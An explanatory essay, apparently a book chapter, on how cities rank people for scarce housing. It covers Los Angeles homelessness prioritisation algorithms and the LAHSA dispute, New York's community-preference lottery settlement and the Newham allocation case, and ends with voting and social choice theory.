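Several members of the same team, working with LAHSA's past data, also developed a method that starts from the benefit of each kind of help. Tang and colleagues used answers to the VI-SPDAT and records of who received which housing to estimate each person's chance of a good outcome under each option. Their method then assigns a person with characteristics x to the option r that maximizes

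m(r, x) − λ(r)

where m(r, x) is the estimated outcome for that person and λ(r) is a price for the option. Nobody pays this price. It stands for the opportunity cost, roughly the benefit that someone else loses when this person takes a scarce home. The program calculates the prices from past data so that, in the long run, it assigns no more of each option than the supply allows.

In the invented case, prices of 45 points for the flat, 20 for the subsidy and zero for services produce the assignment with the most exits. The table shows each chance of leaving homelessness, in percentage points, minus the price:

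| | Services only | Rent subsidy | Supportive flat | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | −5 | Services only |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | 30 | Supportive flat |
| Cal | 40 | 50 | 35 | Rent subsidy |

Each housing option has its own queue, and homes go to whoever has waited longest for that option. A home therefore doesn't have to stand empty while staff collect a batch of applicants to compare. Two people with the same characteristics get the same recommendation. Tang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, the average outcome approaches that of the best possible policy as the amount of data grows.

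Using the Los Angeles data, they estimated that the method would increase exits from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year. They compared people who looked similar in the records but received different help, because they thought an experiment that withheld housing from people in danger could be unethical. If case managers gave flats to people who were worse off in ways the questionnaire missed, the comparison would make flats look less useful than they are, particularly for people like Ana.

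The researchers measured benefit by counting returns to homelessness in the region's database of homeless services. Someone who dies or moves to another state may stop appearing in such a database, which could look like success unless other records show what happened. The community groups had chosen serious harm as the outcome for the new questionnaire to predict, so a city that adopted both tools would be measuring need by serious harm and benefit by returns to homelessness.

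The pricing method may also leave someone like Ana without a home, which conflicts with HUD's instruction to serve the most vulnerable first. The city could reserve some flats for the people in most danger. Giving Ben's flat to Ana, with the subsidy still going to Cal, lowers the expected number of exits from homelessness from 1.55 to 1.3. If every choice were like this one, the city would give up one exit for every four flats it reserved. A council could at least debate whether that was worth it.

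### Equal access and equal outcomes

LAHSA's findings on race raise another choice, between equal access to housing and equal outcomes across groups. For example, two groups of 100 people each might share 100 flats. In both groups, 20% of people would leave homelessness without a flat. With a flat, 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 would.

| Policy | Flats for group 1 | Flats for group 2 | Exits in group 1 | Exits in group 2 | Total exits |
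|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exits | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Equal access | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Equal outcomes | 40 | 60 | 44 | 44 | 88 |

If a share p of each group gets flats, the exit rates are (20 + 60p)% and (20 + 40p)%. These are equal only if nobody is housed. A more accurate vulnerability score doesn't help, because both groups have the same 20% exit rate without a flat. An agency that ranked them by need would treat them alike and still get unequal outcomes.

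In *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, Jo, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that fairness in allocation and fairness in outcomes usually conflict. They also showed that ranking by vulnerability usually leads to unequal outcomes, even if the score is perfectly calibrated (meaning that people with a given score face the risk it indicates).

Even "equal outcomes" can mean incompatible things. Mashiat and colleagues (2022) compared how much a group gains over a baseline with how far it falls short of its best possible outcome. In the example, each group's gain and shortfall add up to what it would gain if everyone in it got a flat, which is 60 exits for group 1 and 40 for group 2. Because these totals differ, the groups can't have both equal gains and equal shortfalls. Under the policy that gives 40 flats to group 1 and 60 to group 2, each group gains 24 exits,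 but group 1 falls short by 36 and group 2 by 16.

A city can't use these results to estimate how much it would have to give up for fairness. In the Los Angeles data, Tang and colleagues found that requiring equality between racial groups, in either allocation or outcomes, reduced total exits very little, probably because people within each group differ a lot, so the program can find people in every group who would benefit greatly from a flat. In the invented example, everyone in a group is identical, which makes the loss from fairness look larger.

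To meet the fairness constraints, the method uses different rules for different groups when it assigns people to housing queues. Two people of different races who gave identical answers could therefore join different queues. A public agency that did this openly would probably face a lawsuit for treating applicants differently because of their race. An agency could try to improve outcomes without such rules, for example by finding out why Black tenants lose their homes more often.

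### Asking officials to choose between policies

Someone has to choose between policies like these, and few officials could say offhand how many exits they would trade for a smaller racial gap. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, proposed asking officials to compare policies two at a time. Each answer rules out some of the weights the official might give to each goal. They showed how a homelessness agency could use the method to choose a housing policy.

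For instance, an official might prefer a policy with 960 exits a year and a gap of 2 percentage points between groups to one with 1,000 exits and a gap of 10. The official is giving up 40 exits to narrow the gap by 8 points, and so values each point at more than 5 exits. If the official also prefers the 960-exit policy to one with 900 exits and no gap, they value each point at less than 30 exits.

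The program doesn't need an exact weight to make a recommendation. Suppose the agency can carry out only policy X, with 980 exits and a gap of 4 points, or policy Y, with 940 exits and a gap of 1 point. If the official's true weight is 30, choosing X is a mistake worth 50 exits. If the true weight is 5, choosing Y is a mistake worth 25. A program that uses minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible mistake, recommends Y. It can also choose the next question that would most usefully narrow the range of weights.

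This is much easier for an official than writing down a weight, and similar questions would have helped Boston's School Committee with its walk-zone seats. But the method works best for a single decision-maker, and the answers cover only the features that the researchers put into the policies. The researchers might have asked a LAHSA official about exits and racial gaps, while a city council member might have cared most about how long a flat stood empty or whether the new tenant came from the city.

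### What does HUD actually require?

City politicians had long complained about vacancies. Mayor Karen Bass called coordinated entry "dysfunctional, impractical and inequitable" in a statement from her office, because homes sat empty while 40,000 people slept on the city's streets. The ranking contributes to the vacancies. Tousignant told KCRW that flats fill slowly because people near the top of the list who live on the streets can be hard to find.

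In the invented case, the flat stands empty for 16 weeks if it goes to Ana and for one week if it goes to Cal. If a tenant typically stays for five years, the extra 15 weeks of lost housing are only about 6% of that time, which may be acceptable in order to house the person in most danger. But the agency could avoid much of this loss without changing the ranking if outreach workers found Ana and replaced her documents before the flat was ready.

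By late 2025, council members wanted to know whether they had to accept the ranking. The Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) records that on December 3 the committee voted 4 to 0, with one member absent, to request reports on whether HUD's requirements matched the way Los Angeles prioritized people by the severity of their needs, and on how other places satisfied HUD. The committee also asked whether a recent cut in the minimum score had filled flats faster, how the new CESTTRR system differed from the old one, and whether rent subsidies could go straight to people who had recently become homeless and had their documents ready.

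The committee's wording reflects how little authority the city had. The committee proposed to "instruct" the city's own housing department, but could only "request" reports from LAHSA and the housing authority. The city had paid for many of the flats, but 13 years after HUD introduced coordinated entry, it had to ask another agency to explain who got them.

Seattle's experience suggests that the federal rules leave local bodies a lot of discretion over how to rank people. Under the same rules, Seattle has changed its ranking criterion several times, and during the pandemic it gave priority to people at high risk from COVID-19. If Cal in the invented case were 70 and had lung disease, that criterion could move him from last place to first. HUD told communities to put the most vulnerable people first, but a local body still had to decide what they were vulnerable to. Los Angeles made that decision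 when it chose jail, hospital and death as the outcomes to predict.

HUD's priorities were also changing. It wanted to limit permanent housing to 30% of Continuum of Care grants and shift the rest to temporary housing, San José Spotlight reported. Santa Clara County and ten other governments and nonprofits sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the plan. In August 2026 a court struck down HUD's attempt to move the money away from permanent housing (Schrank, 2026, *Court strikes down Trump administration bid to shift homelessness funds*). A local official trying to do what the federal government asked would have had to choose between the existing rules, HUD's new policy and the court's ruling.

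### The county leaves and HUD cuts off LAHSA

In April 2025 the county's Board of Supervisors voted to withdraw more than $300 million a year from LAHSA and run its own programs through a new department. Audits had found that LAHSA failed to oversee its spending properly. The county took control of the money on July 1, 2026 (Gerda, 2026, *LA County takes control of its homeless spending from LAHSA*). Bass opposed the county's decision and warned the city against leaving LAHSA too quickly, according to the Miami Herald. In the spring of 2026 she and two council members proposed giving the city a majority on LAHSA's oversight body instead.

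On June 11, 2026, before the county's change took effect, HUD suspended LAHSA while HUD's inspector general investigated the agency. HUD alleged fraud and froze nearly $200 million, according to Scripps News' *Trump administration suspends nearly $200 million for LA’s main homeless agency* (2026). LAHSA denied wrongdoing and sued on June 29.

Judge David Carter heard the case. His *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026) noted that the funding supported shelter, housing and services for over 11,000 people. *Judge pauses Trump administration’s suspension of LA homelessness funds* (Schrank and Cramer, 2026) reported that Carter said LAHSA might be dysfunctional but thousands relied on these services. On August 13 he ordered HUD to pay out $241 million that he considered earmarked for the region, and temporarily kept LAHSA in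 its leading roles. In September an appeals court let most of the order stand, but required HUD only to go ahead with its normal grant competition, not to pay the $241 million.

LAHSA's commission had already voted on September 15 not to try to keep those roles. The city and county both wanted to run the ranking. The decision was up to the general membership of the Continuum of Care, a broad group that includes local government and service provider employees as well as homeless people. In mid-October the members voted 331 to 9 to transfer the first functions to the county, according to Herrera (2026), in *LA County to take over key homelessness program functions amid LAHSA scrutiny*.

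On October 14 the city council told its advisers to pursue possible legal action (*LA Considers Litigation as Officials Seek More Control on Homeless Response* (2026)). It had also directed officials to explore setting up a separate Continuum for the city. The two sides then agreed on how to share data. On October 26, with city officials speaking in support, the members gave the county the last two roles, running the database and coordinated entry (*LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026)).

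LAHSA and HUD settled in November, and Carter approved the agreement on the 16th. Under its terms, HUD will not pursue the suspension and will process the region's application for 2026 funding on its merits. LAHSA will transfer its federal grants, which HUD puts at about $150 million, to the county and then stay out of HUD-funded work, with limited exceptions. Neither side admitted wrongdoing. LAHSA will run one last count of homeless people in January 2027, and the county must take over coordinated entry by December 31, 2027, according to *LAHSA Settles Federal Suspension Lawsuit with HUD* (Hall, 2026).

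Most of this fight was about money, oversight and control. The governments hardly argued in public about whether flats should go to the people in most danger or to those who would benefit most, the question that the researchers had spent years on. The city did want to change the ranking in one important way, however, by giving its own residents an advantage. (New York has had a similar preference for local residents in its lotteries for affordable homes.)

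On October 27 Bass announced a tentative deal with the county that would let the city place people in the supportive housing and other affordable homes it funds. Her office said that 91% of the homes for homeless people in the city were offered to households across the county, with no preference for people from the city, according to Newsroom America's *L.A. to Gain Control Over Who Gets Housed in City-Funded Units* (2026). Councilmember Tim McOsker argued that the city had most of the region's homeless people and the vast majority of the housing and beds for them.

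How much a preference for city residents would hurt people elsewhere depends on the difference between the city's share of homeless people and its share of free flats. For example, a county might have 1,000 homeless people, 600 of them in the main city, and 100 free flats, 90 of them in the city. If everyone has an equal claim, each person has a 10% chance of a flat. If each area houses only its own people, the chance rises to 15% in the city and falls to 2.5% outside it. The city can reasonably answer that its taxpayers paid for the flats and that other cities should build more. But that doesn't help someone like Ana if she sleeps outside the city, because she would be excluded from its flats regardless of her danger or likely benefit.

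The deal may not go that far, since a preference could be just a tie-breaker or cover only some of the flats. In late October, city staff still had to draft a binding version.

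## Affordable housing in New York and Newham: what the law lets a council prefer

Los Angeles wants to give its own residents an advantage over people from neighbouring cities. New York has long done something similar within its own borders, reserving some of the subsidized flats in each new building for people who already live in the surrounding district. After a nine-year lawsuit, it agreed to cut the reserve from half the flats to a fifth. In Newham, a borough in east London, a father of four sued, arguing that the council's housing scheme took too little account of how badly families needed a home. He lost because the judges thought the council should decide how much weight to give that need.

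### How New York's lottery works

New York gives private developers tax breaks, loans and permission to build more densely, and in return they let some flats at limited rents to households within set income ranges. In the lawsuit over the reserve, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described how developers find tenants (*Noel v. City of New York*, 2023). People apply to a building through a city website, which gives each application a random number. The developer then goes through the applications in number order and offers flats to eligible applicants.

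The reserve changes this order. Under the old rule, the developer skipped most outsiders until residents of the building's community district (the city has 59) had filled half the flats. All remaining applicants, including locals, then competed for the other flats by lottery number. The reserve began at 30% in about 1988, and the housing department raised it to 50% in 2002. It applies only to the first tenants of a new flat.

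Boston also filled its reserved school seats first, so its reserve had almost no effect, because local children would have won about half the seats anyway. In New York, locals are usually a small minority of a building's applicants, so filling the reserved apartments first gives them a very large advantage.

### Why the city wanted the reserve

In court, the city defended the policy by saying that it helped people with low incomes stay in their neighbourhoods and helped the city get new housing approved. Residents often oppose a new building because they fear it will push up rents and force them out. If the city promises half the flats to people from the district, a council member can offer constituents something in return for supporting a project.

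The journalist Errol Louis took a harsher view of the politics, arguing that the policy let officials overcome opposition in rich white neighbourhoods without desegregating them, and let politicians of colour keep their political bases.

The reserve was a crude way to prevent displacement, because a household qualified no matter how recently it had moved to the district or how secure its current home was. One housing official wrote in an email that the department justified the policy as preventing displacement, but "we don't have good metrics to show that displacement is occurring". Leah Goodridge, a tenants' lawyer on the city's planning commission, told City Limits that lottery flats can cost more than local residents can afford. These objections are weaker against the political argument, since people may support a building because they hope to get a flat in it, even if few of them ever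 do.

### How a neutral rule favours one group

Suppose a building with 100 flats attracts 10,000 eligible applicants. Of the 500 who live in the district, 400 belong to group A and 100 to group B. Of the 9,500 outsiders, 1,900 belong to group A and 7,600 to group B. The table shows how many flats each group can expect, and the chances per 1,000 applicants:

| Share reserved for locals | Local's chance | Outsider's chance | Flats for group A | Flats for group B | Group A's chance | Group B's chance |
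|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 23 | 77 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 105 | 5.0 | 51 | 49 | 22 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 48 | 8.0 | 34 | 66 | 15 | 8.5 |
| 15% | 38 | 8.5 | 31 | 69 | 14 | 8.9 |

The rule treats locals from both groups identically. But when it reserves half the flats for them, an applicant from group A is 3.5 times as likely to get one as an applicant from group B, because group A makes up most of the district and few of the outside applicants. Cutting the reserve to 20% reduces this ratio to about 1.75.

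### The evidence in Winfield v. City of New York

In 2015, Black New Yorkers sued the city under the Fair Housing Act. The case began as Winfield v. City of New York and later took the name of another plaintiff, Shauna Noel. The plaintiffs claimed that the reserve had a disparate impact on Black applicants, that it perpetuated segregation, and that the city was discriminating intentionally. (Unlike bus riders, tenants can sue over disparate impact themselves.)

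Their expert, the Queens College sociologist Andrew Beveridge, analysed 168 lotteries in *Expert Report of Professor Andrew A Beveridge* (2019). The lotteries had awarded 10,245 flats and drawn more than 7.2 million applications. In districts with a white majority, locals had about 15 chances in 1,000 of getting a flat, and outsiders had about 0.5 in 1,000. White households made up 27% of the applicants who benefited from the reserve there and 10% of those who didn't. For Black households, the figures were 11% and 34%. In districts with a Black majority, the reserve favoured Black applicants over the other groups.

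Beveridge also found that reserving half a building could in effect reserve all the flats of a particular type. Because developers filled the reserved flats first, locals sometimes took, for example, every one-bedroom flat at a certain rent before any outsider without a disability was considered. He counted 61 types of flat, covering 565 flats, in which this seems to have happened. Most were among the cheaper ones.

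The city's expert, the statistician Bernard Siskin, added up the results across the whole city. His *Sur-Reply Expert Report* (2019) estimated that developers had considered 13.2% of eligible Black applicants and 12.8% of eligible white ones. He also objected that Beveridge had compared locals with outsiders instead of comparing lotteries with the reserve to the same lotteries without it. The city had also argued, in a rebuttal published by WBUR (2019), that Black and Hispanic New Yorkers won a disproportionate number of lottery flats.

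For his own comparison, Siskin simulated the lotteries 1,000 times with the reserve and without it. He measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be spread evenly. New York's index for Black and white residents was about 0.8. The lottery made the city slightly less segregated in both cases, but the reserve reduced the improvement by 0.0002, which Siskin called trivial.

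The two experts' findings can both be true. Suppose the city in the example also builds in districts where all the local applicants belong to group B. With half the flats reserved, group A gets only about 12 of every 100 flats there, instead of 23. If the city builds two and a half times as many flats in those districts as in the first one, group A's gains and losses cancel out. Neither group then loses flats overall, but the reserve still steers each group towards the districts where it already lives. *Plaintiffs move for summary judgment against City in outsider-restriction case* describes a more extreme example that the plaintiffs put to Siskin, in which a city has four boroughs, each home to a single racial group, and residents of a borough have priority for its new housing. Every group could get its fair share of flats while the boroughs stayed completely segregated. Siskin accepted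 that a policy could perpetuate segregation without having a disparate impact.

His figure of 0.0002 is also less reassuring than it looks, because no way of allocating 10,000 flats could change the index much in a city with more than three million homes. But by Siskin's calculations, ending the reserve would have increased the lottery's effect on segregation between Black and white residents by nearly a fifth.

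But his simulation assumed that the city would build the same projects in the same places without the reserve. He noted that segregation could increase if ending the reserve drastically reduced construction. This was potentially the city's best argument, and the simulation couldn't test it. The later cut to 20% hasn't obviously stopped building, since lotteries for new rental buildings offered about 13,400 flats in 2025, but many of those projects probably won approval before the cut.

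### What the court decided, and what it didn't

In 2023 Judge Laura Taylor Swain dismissed the disparate-impact claim because the reserve both helped and hurt each racial group, depending on the district. She might have ruled differently if the plaintiffs had argued that some districts offered better opportunities than others, but they had dropped that argument and insisted that applicants had a right to compete equally everywhere.

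A suburb would have had more trouble defending the same policy in court. An essay published by the Furman Center, a housing research centre at New York University, quotes a 2002 ruling against local preferences in suburbs of Boston. The judge reasoned that if a town has a smaller share of minority residents than the area its applicants come from, favouring its residents is bound to hurt minorities. A white suburb has no Black districts to offset that effect, so the outcome of a case depends heavily on the area over which the court adds up the results.

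Swain left the other two claims for trial. She held that a policy that significantly slowed integration could unlawfully perpetuate segregation, even when the city was becoming less segregated overall. On intent, a jury would have to decide whether the city was responding only to people's fear of losing their homes or partly to their fear of racial change.

Vicki Been, who had run the housing department, defended the policy but admitted in a deposition that she wouldn't choose it if her only goal were to reduce segregation, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The city was therefore giving up some integration in exchange for local support and protection from displacement, but it never said how much it was willing to give up.

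### The settlement and the rule in 2026

The two sides settled when the case was close to trial, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of Noel v. City of New York* (2024). As a candidate, Eric Adams had criticized using the reserve in all neighbourhoods, but as mayor he resisted a settlement until August 2023, The City (2024) reported. Swain approved the agreement in January 2024 without commenting on either side's arguments, so no court has decided whether reserving half the flats was legal. The housing department told Norwood News that it had faced "a serious risk of losing the community preference altogether".

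In the *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024), the city admitted no liability but agreed to reserve for locals no more than 20% of the flats in a lottery. The limit falls to 15% for lotteries first advertised after April 30, 2029. A separate 2017 settlement still allows 50% in one area, the Broadway Triangle. The city must oppose anyone who asks it for a higher share. It also gave up the right to seek a change on the grounds that residents fear displacement or that it needs to win support for new housing, its main arguments for the reserve. The court can enforce the terms until at least April 2036.

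Andrew Cuomo tried to revive those arguments in his unsuccessful 2025 run for mayor. He proposed reopening the settlement to restore the preference at least in neighbourhoods that were getting a disproportionate share of the affordable housing. He argued that many of these were poor communities of colour whose residents would now lose flats to applicants from across the city. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, who edits Remapping Debate, replied there in *Cuomo seeks to reinvigorate housing segregation in NYC* (2025) that the citywide applicants were also disproportionately Black and Hispanic, and that the settlement ruled out Cuomo's reasons.

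The 20% limit was still in force in May 2026, according to Remapping Debate's *Will HPD resist the zombie calls to narrow the housing lottery door* (2026). By then, a Furman Center brief with Been as its lead author had suggested a single citywide lottery and raised the possibility of giving priority to households that had waited longest. The same lawyer objected that this would rank some families as more deserving of housing than others. Newham was already ranking most of its applicants by waiting time when Mr Ahmad took it to court.

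### Reasonable preference in Newham

The Housing Act 1996 didn't give anyone a right to a council home. It required each council to have a scheme for allocating its homes, and to frame the scheme so that it gave "reasonable preference" to five groups. The House of Lords' *Ahmad, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Newham* (2009) sets them out:

- homeless people
- people to whom a council owes certain legal duties because of homelessness
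- people in insanitary, overcrowded or otherwise unsatisfactory housing
- people who need to move for medical or welfare reasons
- people who need to live in a particular part of the borough to avoid hardship

A council could also give extra preference to people in these groups who had urgent needs. Beyond the Act's requirements, it could choose its own principles.

Newham let about three-quarters of its homes by advertising them and inviting applicants to bid. If several bidders belonged to the five groups, the home went to whoever had been registered in that category longest. Up to 5% of these homes could go to existing tenants who wanted another home of the same size. The council offered the remaining quarter directly, and those offers came first. Some went to people in extreme need, such as those who could not stay where they were because of a medical condition. Others went to tenants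 who had to leave for major repairs or were willing to give up a larger home.

Mr Ahmad had been on the waiting list since 1999. He, his wife and their four children lived in a two-bedroom flat. One child had serious physical disabilities, and another had a behaviour disorder and allergies. When he bid for a home, none of this gave him an advantage over anyone else in the five groups. The High Court and the Court of Appeal found the scheme unlawful because it didn't do enough to identify the people in greatest need and put them first.

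Suppose a council scored each family's need out of 10 and added w points for every year on the list. A family with a need of 9 that has waited 3 years scores 9 + 3w, and a family with a need of 4 that has waited 8 years scores 4 + 8w. The family in greater need comes first only if w is below 1. Newham ranked bidders within the five groups only by their years on the list, ignoring differences in need. The lower courts thought the law required need to count, though they didn't say how much.

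### Why the judges left the weighing to the council

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously disagreed. Lord Neuberger pointed out that the Act said a council "may" give extra preference to urgent cases and set priorities among the five groups, which implied it didn't have to do either. Baroness Hale added that the Act gave preference to groups of people, not to individual households within them. Newham could also let 5% of the advertised homes to existing tenants, because a reasonable preference didn't mean absolute priority.

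The judges also doubted that courts could weigh these factors well. If a court gives more weight to one factor, Hale wrote, the others must count for less, and the people who lose out are not in court to object. A council that ranked everyone by need would also have to keep reassessing them as their circumstances changed. Lord Scott expected a points system to produce endless challenges from applicants comparing their scores with other people's. The same worry would apply to the scores Los Angeles gives homeless applicants. Neuberger called Newham's method "rough and ready", but thought waiting time was clear, cheap to administer and hard to manipulate.

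Hale's point about absent applicants is a strong argument against letting a judge move one family up the list, but a weaker one against requiring a council to take differences in need into account, because the council could still choose the weights. The judges also rejected that requirement, and their best reason was probably the wording of the Act.

The Lords did leave some limits in place. Hale suggested that it might be irrational to put small families ahead of large ones, people from outside the borough ahead of residents, or the newest applicants ahead of those who had waited longest. But Dave (2009), in *Ahmad* on the housing law blog Nearly Legal, thought the Lords had gone a long way towards destroying the earlier case law and predicted that councils would be delighted.

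The Localism Act 2011 later gave English councils more freedom to decide who could join the waiting list. In *R (Jakimaviciute) v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a council's rules on who qualifies are subject to the duty to give reasonable preference, so a council can't avoid the duty by refusing to register the people it is supposed to prefer. Discrimination law offers another way to challenge a scheme. *Allocation schemes and unlawful discrimination* (Madge-Wyld, 2023) discusses this route, starting from *Ahmad*.

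### What a program would need to be told

A program that ran New York's lottery could apply most of the settlement as a numerical constraint. It would need the date of the advertisement, the number of flats, the applicants' addresses, and whether a flat had been let before. When a local gets a flat through another preference, the program would also have to count that flat towards the limit. If 20 of a building's 100 flats are reserved for locals and 3 locals get flats set aside for people with disabilities, only 17 reserved flats remain.

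The instruction "no more than 20% local tenants" would be wrong, however, because the settlement limits only the advantage locals get, and they can still win other flats by luck. In the example with 10,000 applicants, a 20% reserve leads to about 24 local tenants, so a program that stopped at 20 would turn away people who had won fairly. The settlement also applies the limit to the lottery as a whole, so the city would have to decide separately whether locals may take all the flats of one type.

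Newham's program would need different instructions. It would have to identify who belonged to the five groups, but the Act doesn't say how to rank them, so the council would have to supply that rule. A programmer also can't get a percentage from the word "reasonable". The Lords accepted a scheme in which about 95% of the advertised homes went to the five groups, but didn't say how low the share could go.

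In Newham, a program that learned from experience might find that giving need more weight prevented more illness or homelessness. But the Act allowed the council to allocate homes only in accordance with its scheme, so the program couldn't use the new weights until the council had adopted them.

The program would also need different rules for each country. New York's settlement limits the advantage given to local residents, while the English Act listed a connection to the area among the factors a council could consider. The rules also differ in scale, since New York's reserve favours one part of the city over the rest and the English rule concerns a whole borough. Even so, applying the 20% limit in London would impose a constraint that the Act didn't contain.

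## Who should set the objective: four answers

One answer is that a city's program should serve the objective of the body with legal authority. The House of Lords gave this answer when it left Newham to decide how much a family's need should count. Other people would add up what the residents want. Some lawyers would treat the law as a limit and leave room for discretion within it. Many of the researchers who build these programs would rather not choose an objective, and would have the program show officials the trade-offs.

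### The body with legal authority

Jarrett Walker takes this view of bus networks, and it is also the starting point of agency law, the rules courts have developed for people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these rules to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A human agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal granted. The agent must interpret ambiguous instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and must sometimes go back and ask.

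The main argument for this answer is accountability, since voters can remove a council but not a programmer. A vote also settles the dispute, at least for a while. Once Houston's board had chosen 80% for ridership, the designers could plan the network whether or not they agreed, and furious residents of the northeast knew who was responsible.

The body with authority often hasn't set an objective. Boston's School Committee had undisputed power over its school seats but never chose the order in which the program filled them. In other disputes, several bodies have authority. Agency law calls them coprincipals but offers little help when they disagree. The agent can ask all of them to consent. A trustee with several beneficiaries has to treat them impartially, but a fire chief could call either equal travel times or the lowest average travel time impartial. Kolt quotes the law professors Lina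 Khan and David Pozen, who wrote that a fiduciary (someone legally bound to serve another's interests) with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

Economists have a more precise account of divided authority, which they call common agency. Several principals each try to influence one agent, through budgets or conditions for example, and each principal's best offer depends on what the others offer. Suppose a homelessness agency can rank applicants in three ways, and a federal funder and a city can each attach money to the rankings they like. The table shows what each ranking is worth to them and what they might offer, in millions of dollars:

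| Ranking | Worth to funder | Worth to city | Funder offers | City offers | Agency receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most danger first | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fastest to move in | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the agency picks the compromise, the funder comes out 3 ahead and the city 2 ahead, and neither can do better by changing its offers. The compromise is also worth the most to the two combined. Bernheim and Whinston showed that if each principal's offers reflect how much more it values one result than another, the agent chooses what is worth most to all the parties combined.

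This offers limited reassurance because "all the parties" means the agency and those with money to offer, not the people waiting for flats. The agency also receives 3 whatever it does, so the result depends on it breaking the tie in the way that suits both principals. In *Decomposing Common Agency*, Feng (2026) gives an example in which each principal has made its best possible offer given the others, but the arrangement still fails because the principals need the agent to break ties in different ways.

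Feng also studied two principals who control different parts of the outcome. In some equilibria, one offers a few broad regimes and the other adapts freely within whichever applies, as when a federal regulator sets the framework and state agencies fill in the details. Housing for homeless people in the United States worked roughly like this for years, with HUD setting the framework and local bodies choosing how to measure vulnerability, until the framework came into dispute in 2026.

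Nobody can offer a program a bigger budget, as they can a human agency, so the bargaining has to happen earlier, among the people who fund, write and configure it. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) warns that algorithms can reduce accountability by moving discretion into less visible places. Boston's seat order is a good example.

Defenders of legal authority can reply that authority is at least something a city can assign. Los Angeles argued for months over who should run the housing ranking, and an October 2026 vote gave the job to the county. The vote meant that staff would eventually know whose instructions to follow, though it didn't make the county's ranking right or give anything to homeless people whose own cities had little say.

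### Adding up what residents want

A council is itself an agent, since it acts for the residents. So a city might skip the council and build the objective directly from residents' preferences. The best argument for doing this comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that under certain conditions a city's objective has to be a weighted sum:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

Here uᵢ is how much resident i values a result, and aᵢ is the weight the city gives that resident. Harsanyi assumed that the city and each resident value a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible results, and that they all agree on the probabilities. He also assumed that the city respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers one gamble to another if some residents do and none prefer the other.

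These mild-looking conditions can rule out a compromise plan. In the invented school board example, plan A saves $10 million and changes start times at 80% of schools, plan B saves $4 million and changes 20%, and plan C saves $6 million and changes 50%. Suppose taxpayers care only about the average saving and families only about the average share of schools that change. A coin toss between A and B would save $7 million and change 50% of schools on average. Taxpayers prefer the toss to C and families are indifferent, so the city must prefer the toss too. Because the city values the toss at the average of A and B, it must value at least one of those plans more than C, so no weight ever selects C.

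Most board members would probably find C a sensible compromise and the coin toss absurd. If so, they reject at least one of the assumptions, most likely the one about gambles. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. Suppose a flat would benefit Ana and Ben equally. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether the city gives the flat to Ana, gives it to Ben or draws lots. New York draws lots for its affordable flats partly because many people think every applicant deserves a chance, but giving everyone a chance does not raise the weighted sum.

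Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't provide the weights or a scale for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Boston had to invent both for its survey on school start times, and another district could have drawn different conclusions from the same answers.

The assumption about shared probabilities also often fails. San Francisco's board members disagreed about whether limiting school choice would strengthen neighbourhood schools or trap children in weak ones. That dispute is partly about values and partly about what would happen, and the board can't determine whose forecast is right by adding up preferences.

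### A board that goes round in circles

If nobody can compare how strongly people feel, a city can still ask them to rank the options. Suppose the three members of the school board rank the plans like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A | C | B |
| Member 2 | B | A | C |
| Member 3 | C | B | A |

Member 1 wants savings. Member 2 would rather leave families alone, but thinks that if the district is going to upset half of them, it may as well take the full savings. Member 3 likes the compromise and otherwise wants little disruption.

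Members 1 and 2 prefer A to C, members 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and members 2 and 3 prefer B to A. Whichever plan the board adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. If the board votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan left out of the first vote always wins, so the chair can decide the result by setting the order of the votes.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no better voting rule can fully solve this problem. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and he asked for four things:

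- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings and never produces a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies all four of Arrow's conditions. This result applies to a council's votes as much as to a poll of residents, so it isn't a reason to trust one over the other.

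Cycles don't occur when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The favourite of the member in the middle then beats every other option. In the example, the plans run from B (little disruption) through C to A (a lot), and the cycle occurs because member 2 likes C least. If member 2 ranked C above A, C would beat both of the others. Houston's choice of a share for ridership probably met this condition, since a board member who wants 70% will usually prefer 80% to 90%. But once a board also has to decide how much service poor neighbourhoods should get, the options no longer lie along one line and cycles can occur again.

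### When it pays to mislead the program

People may not answer honestly, even under a rule that works well when they do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes is a dictatorship if it gives everyone a best move that doesn't depend on what others do. His proof assumes that the procedure leaves nothing to chance and that people may have any preferences about the outcome. Under any other procedure with at least three possible outcomes, some people will sometimes do better by working out how others will vote and voting accordingly.

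For example, suppose the school board votes on A against C and then puts the winner against B. If everyone votes honestly, A beats C and then loses to B, member 1's last choice. But if member 1 votes for C in the first round, despite preferring A, C wins and then beats B.

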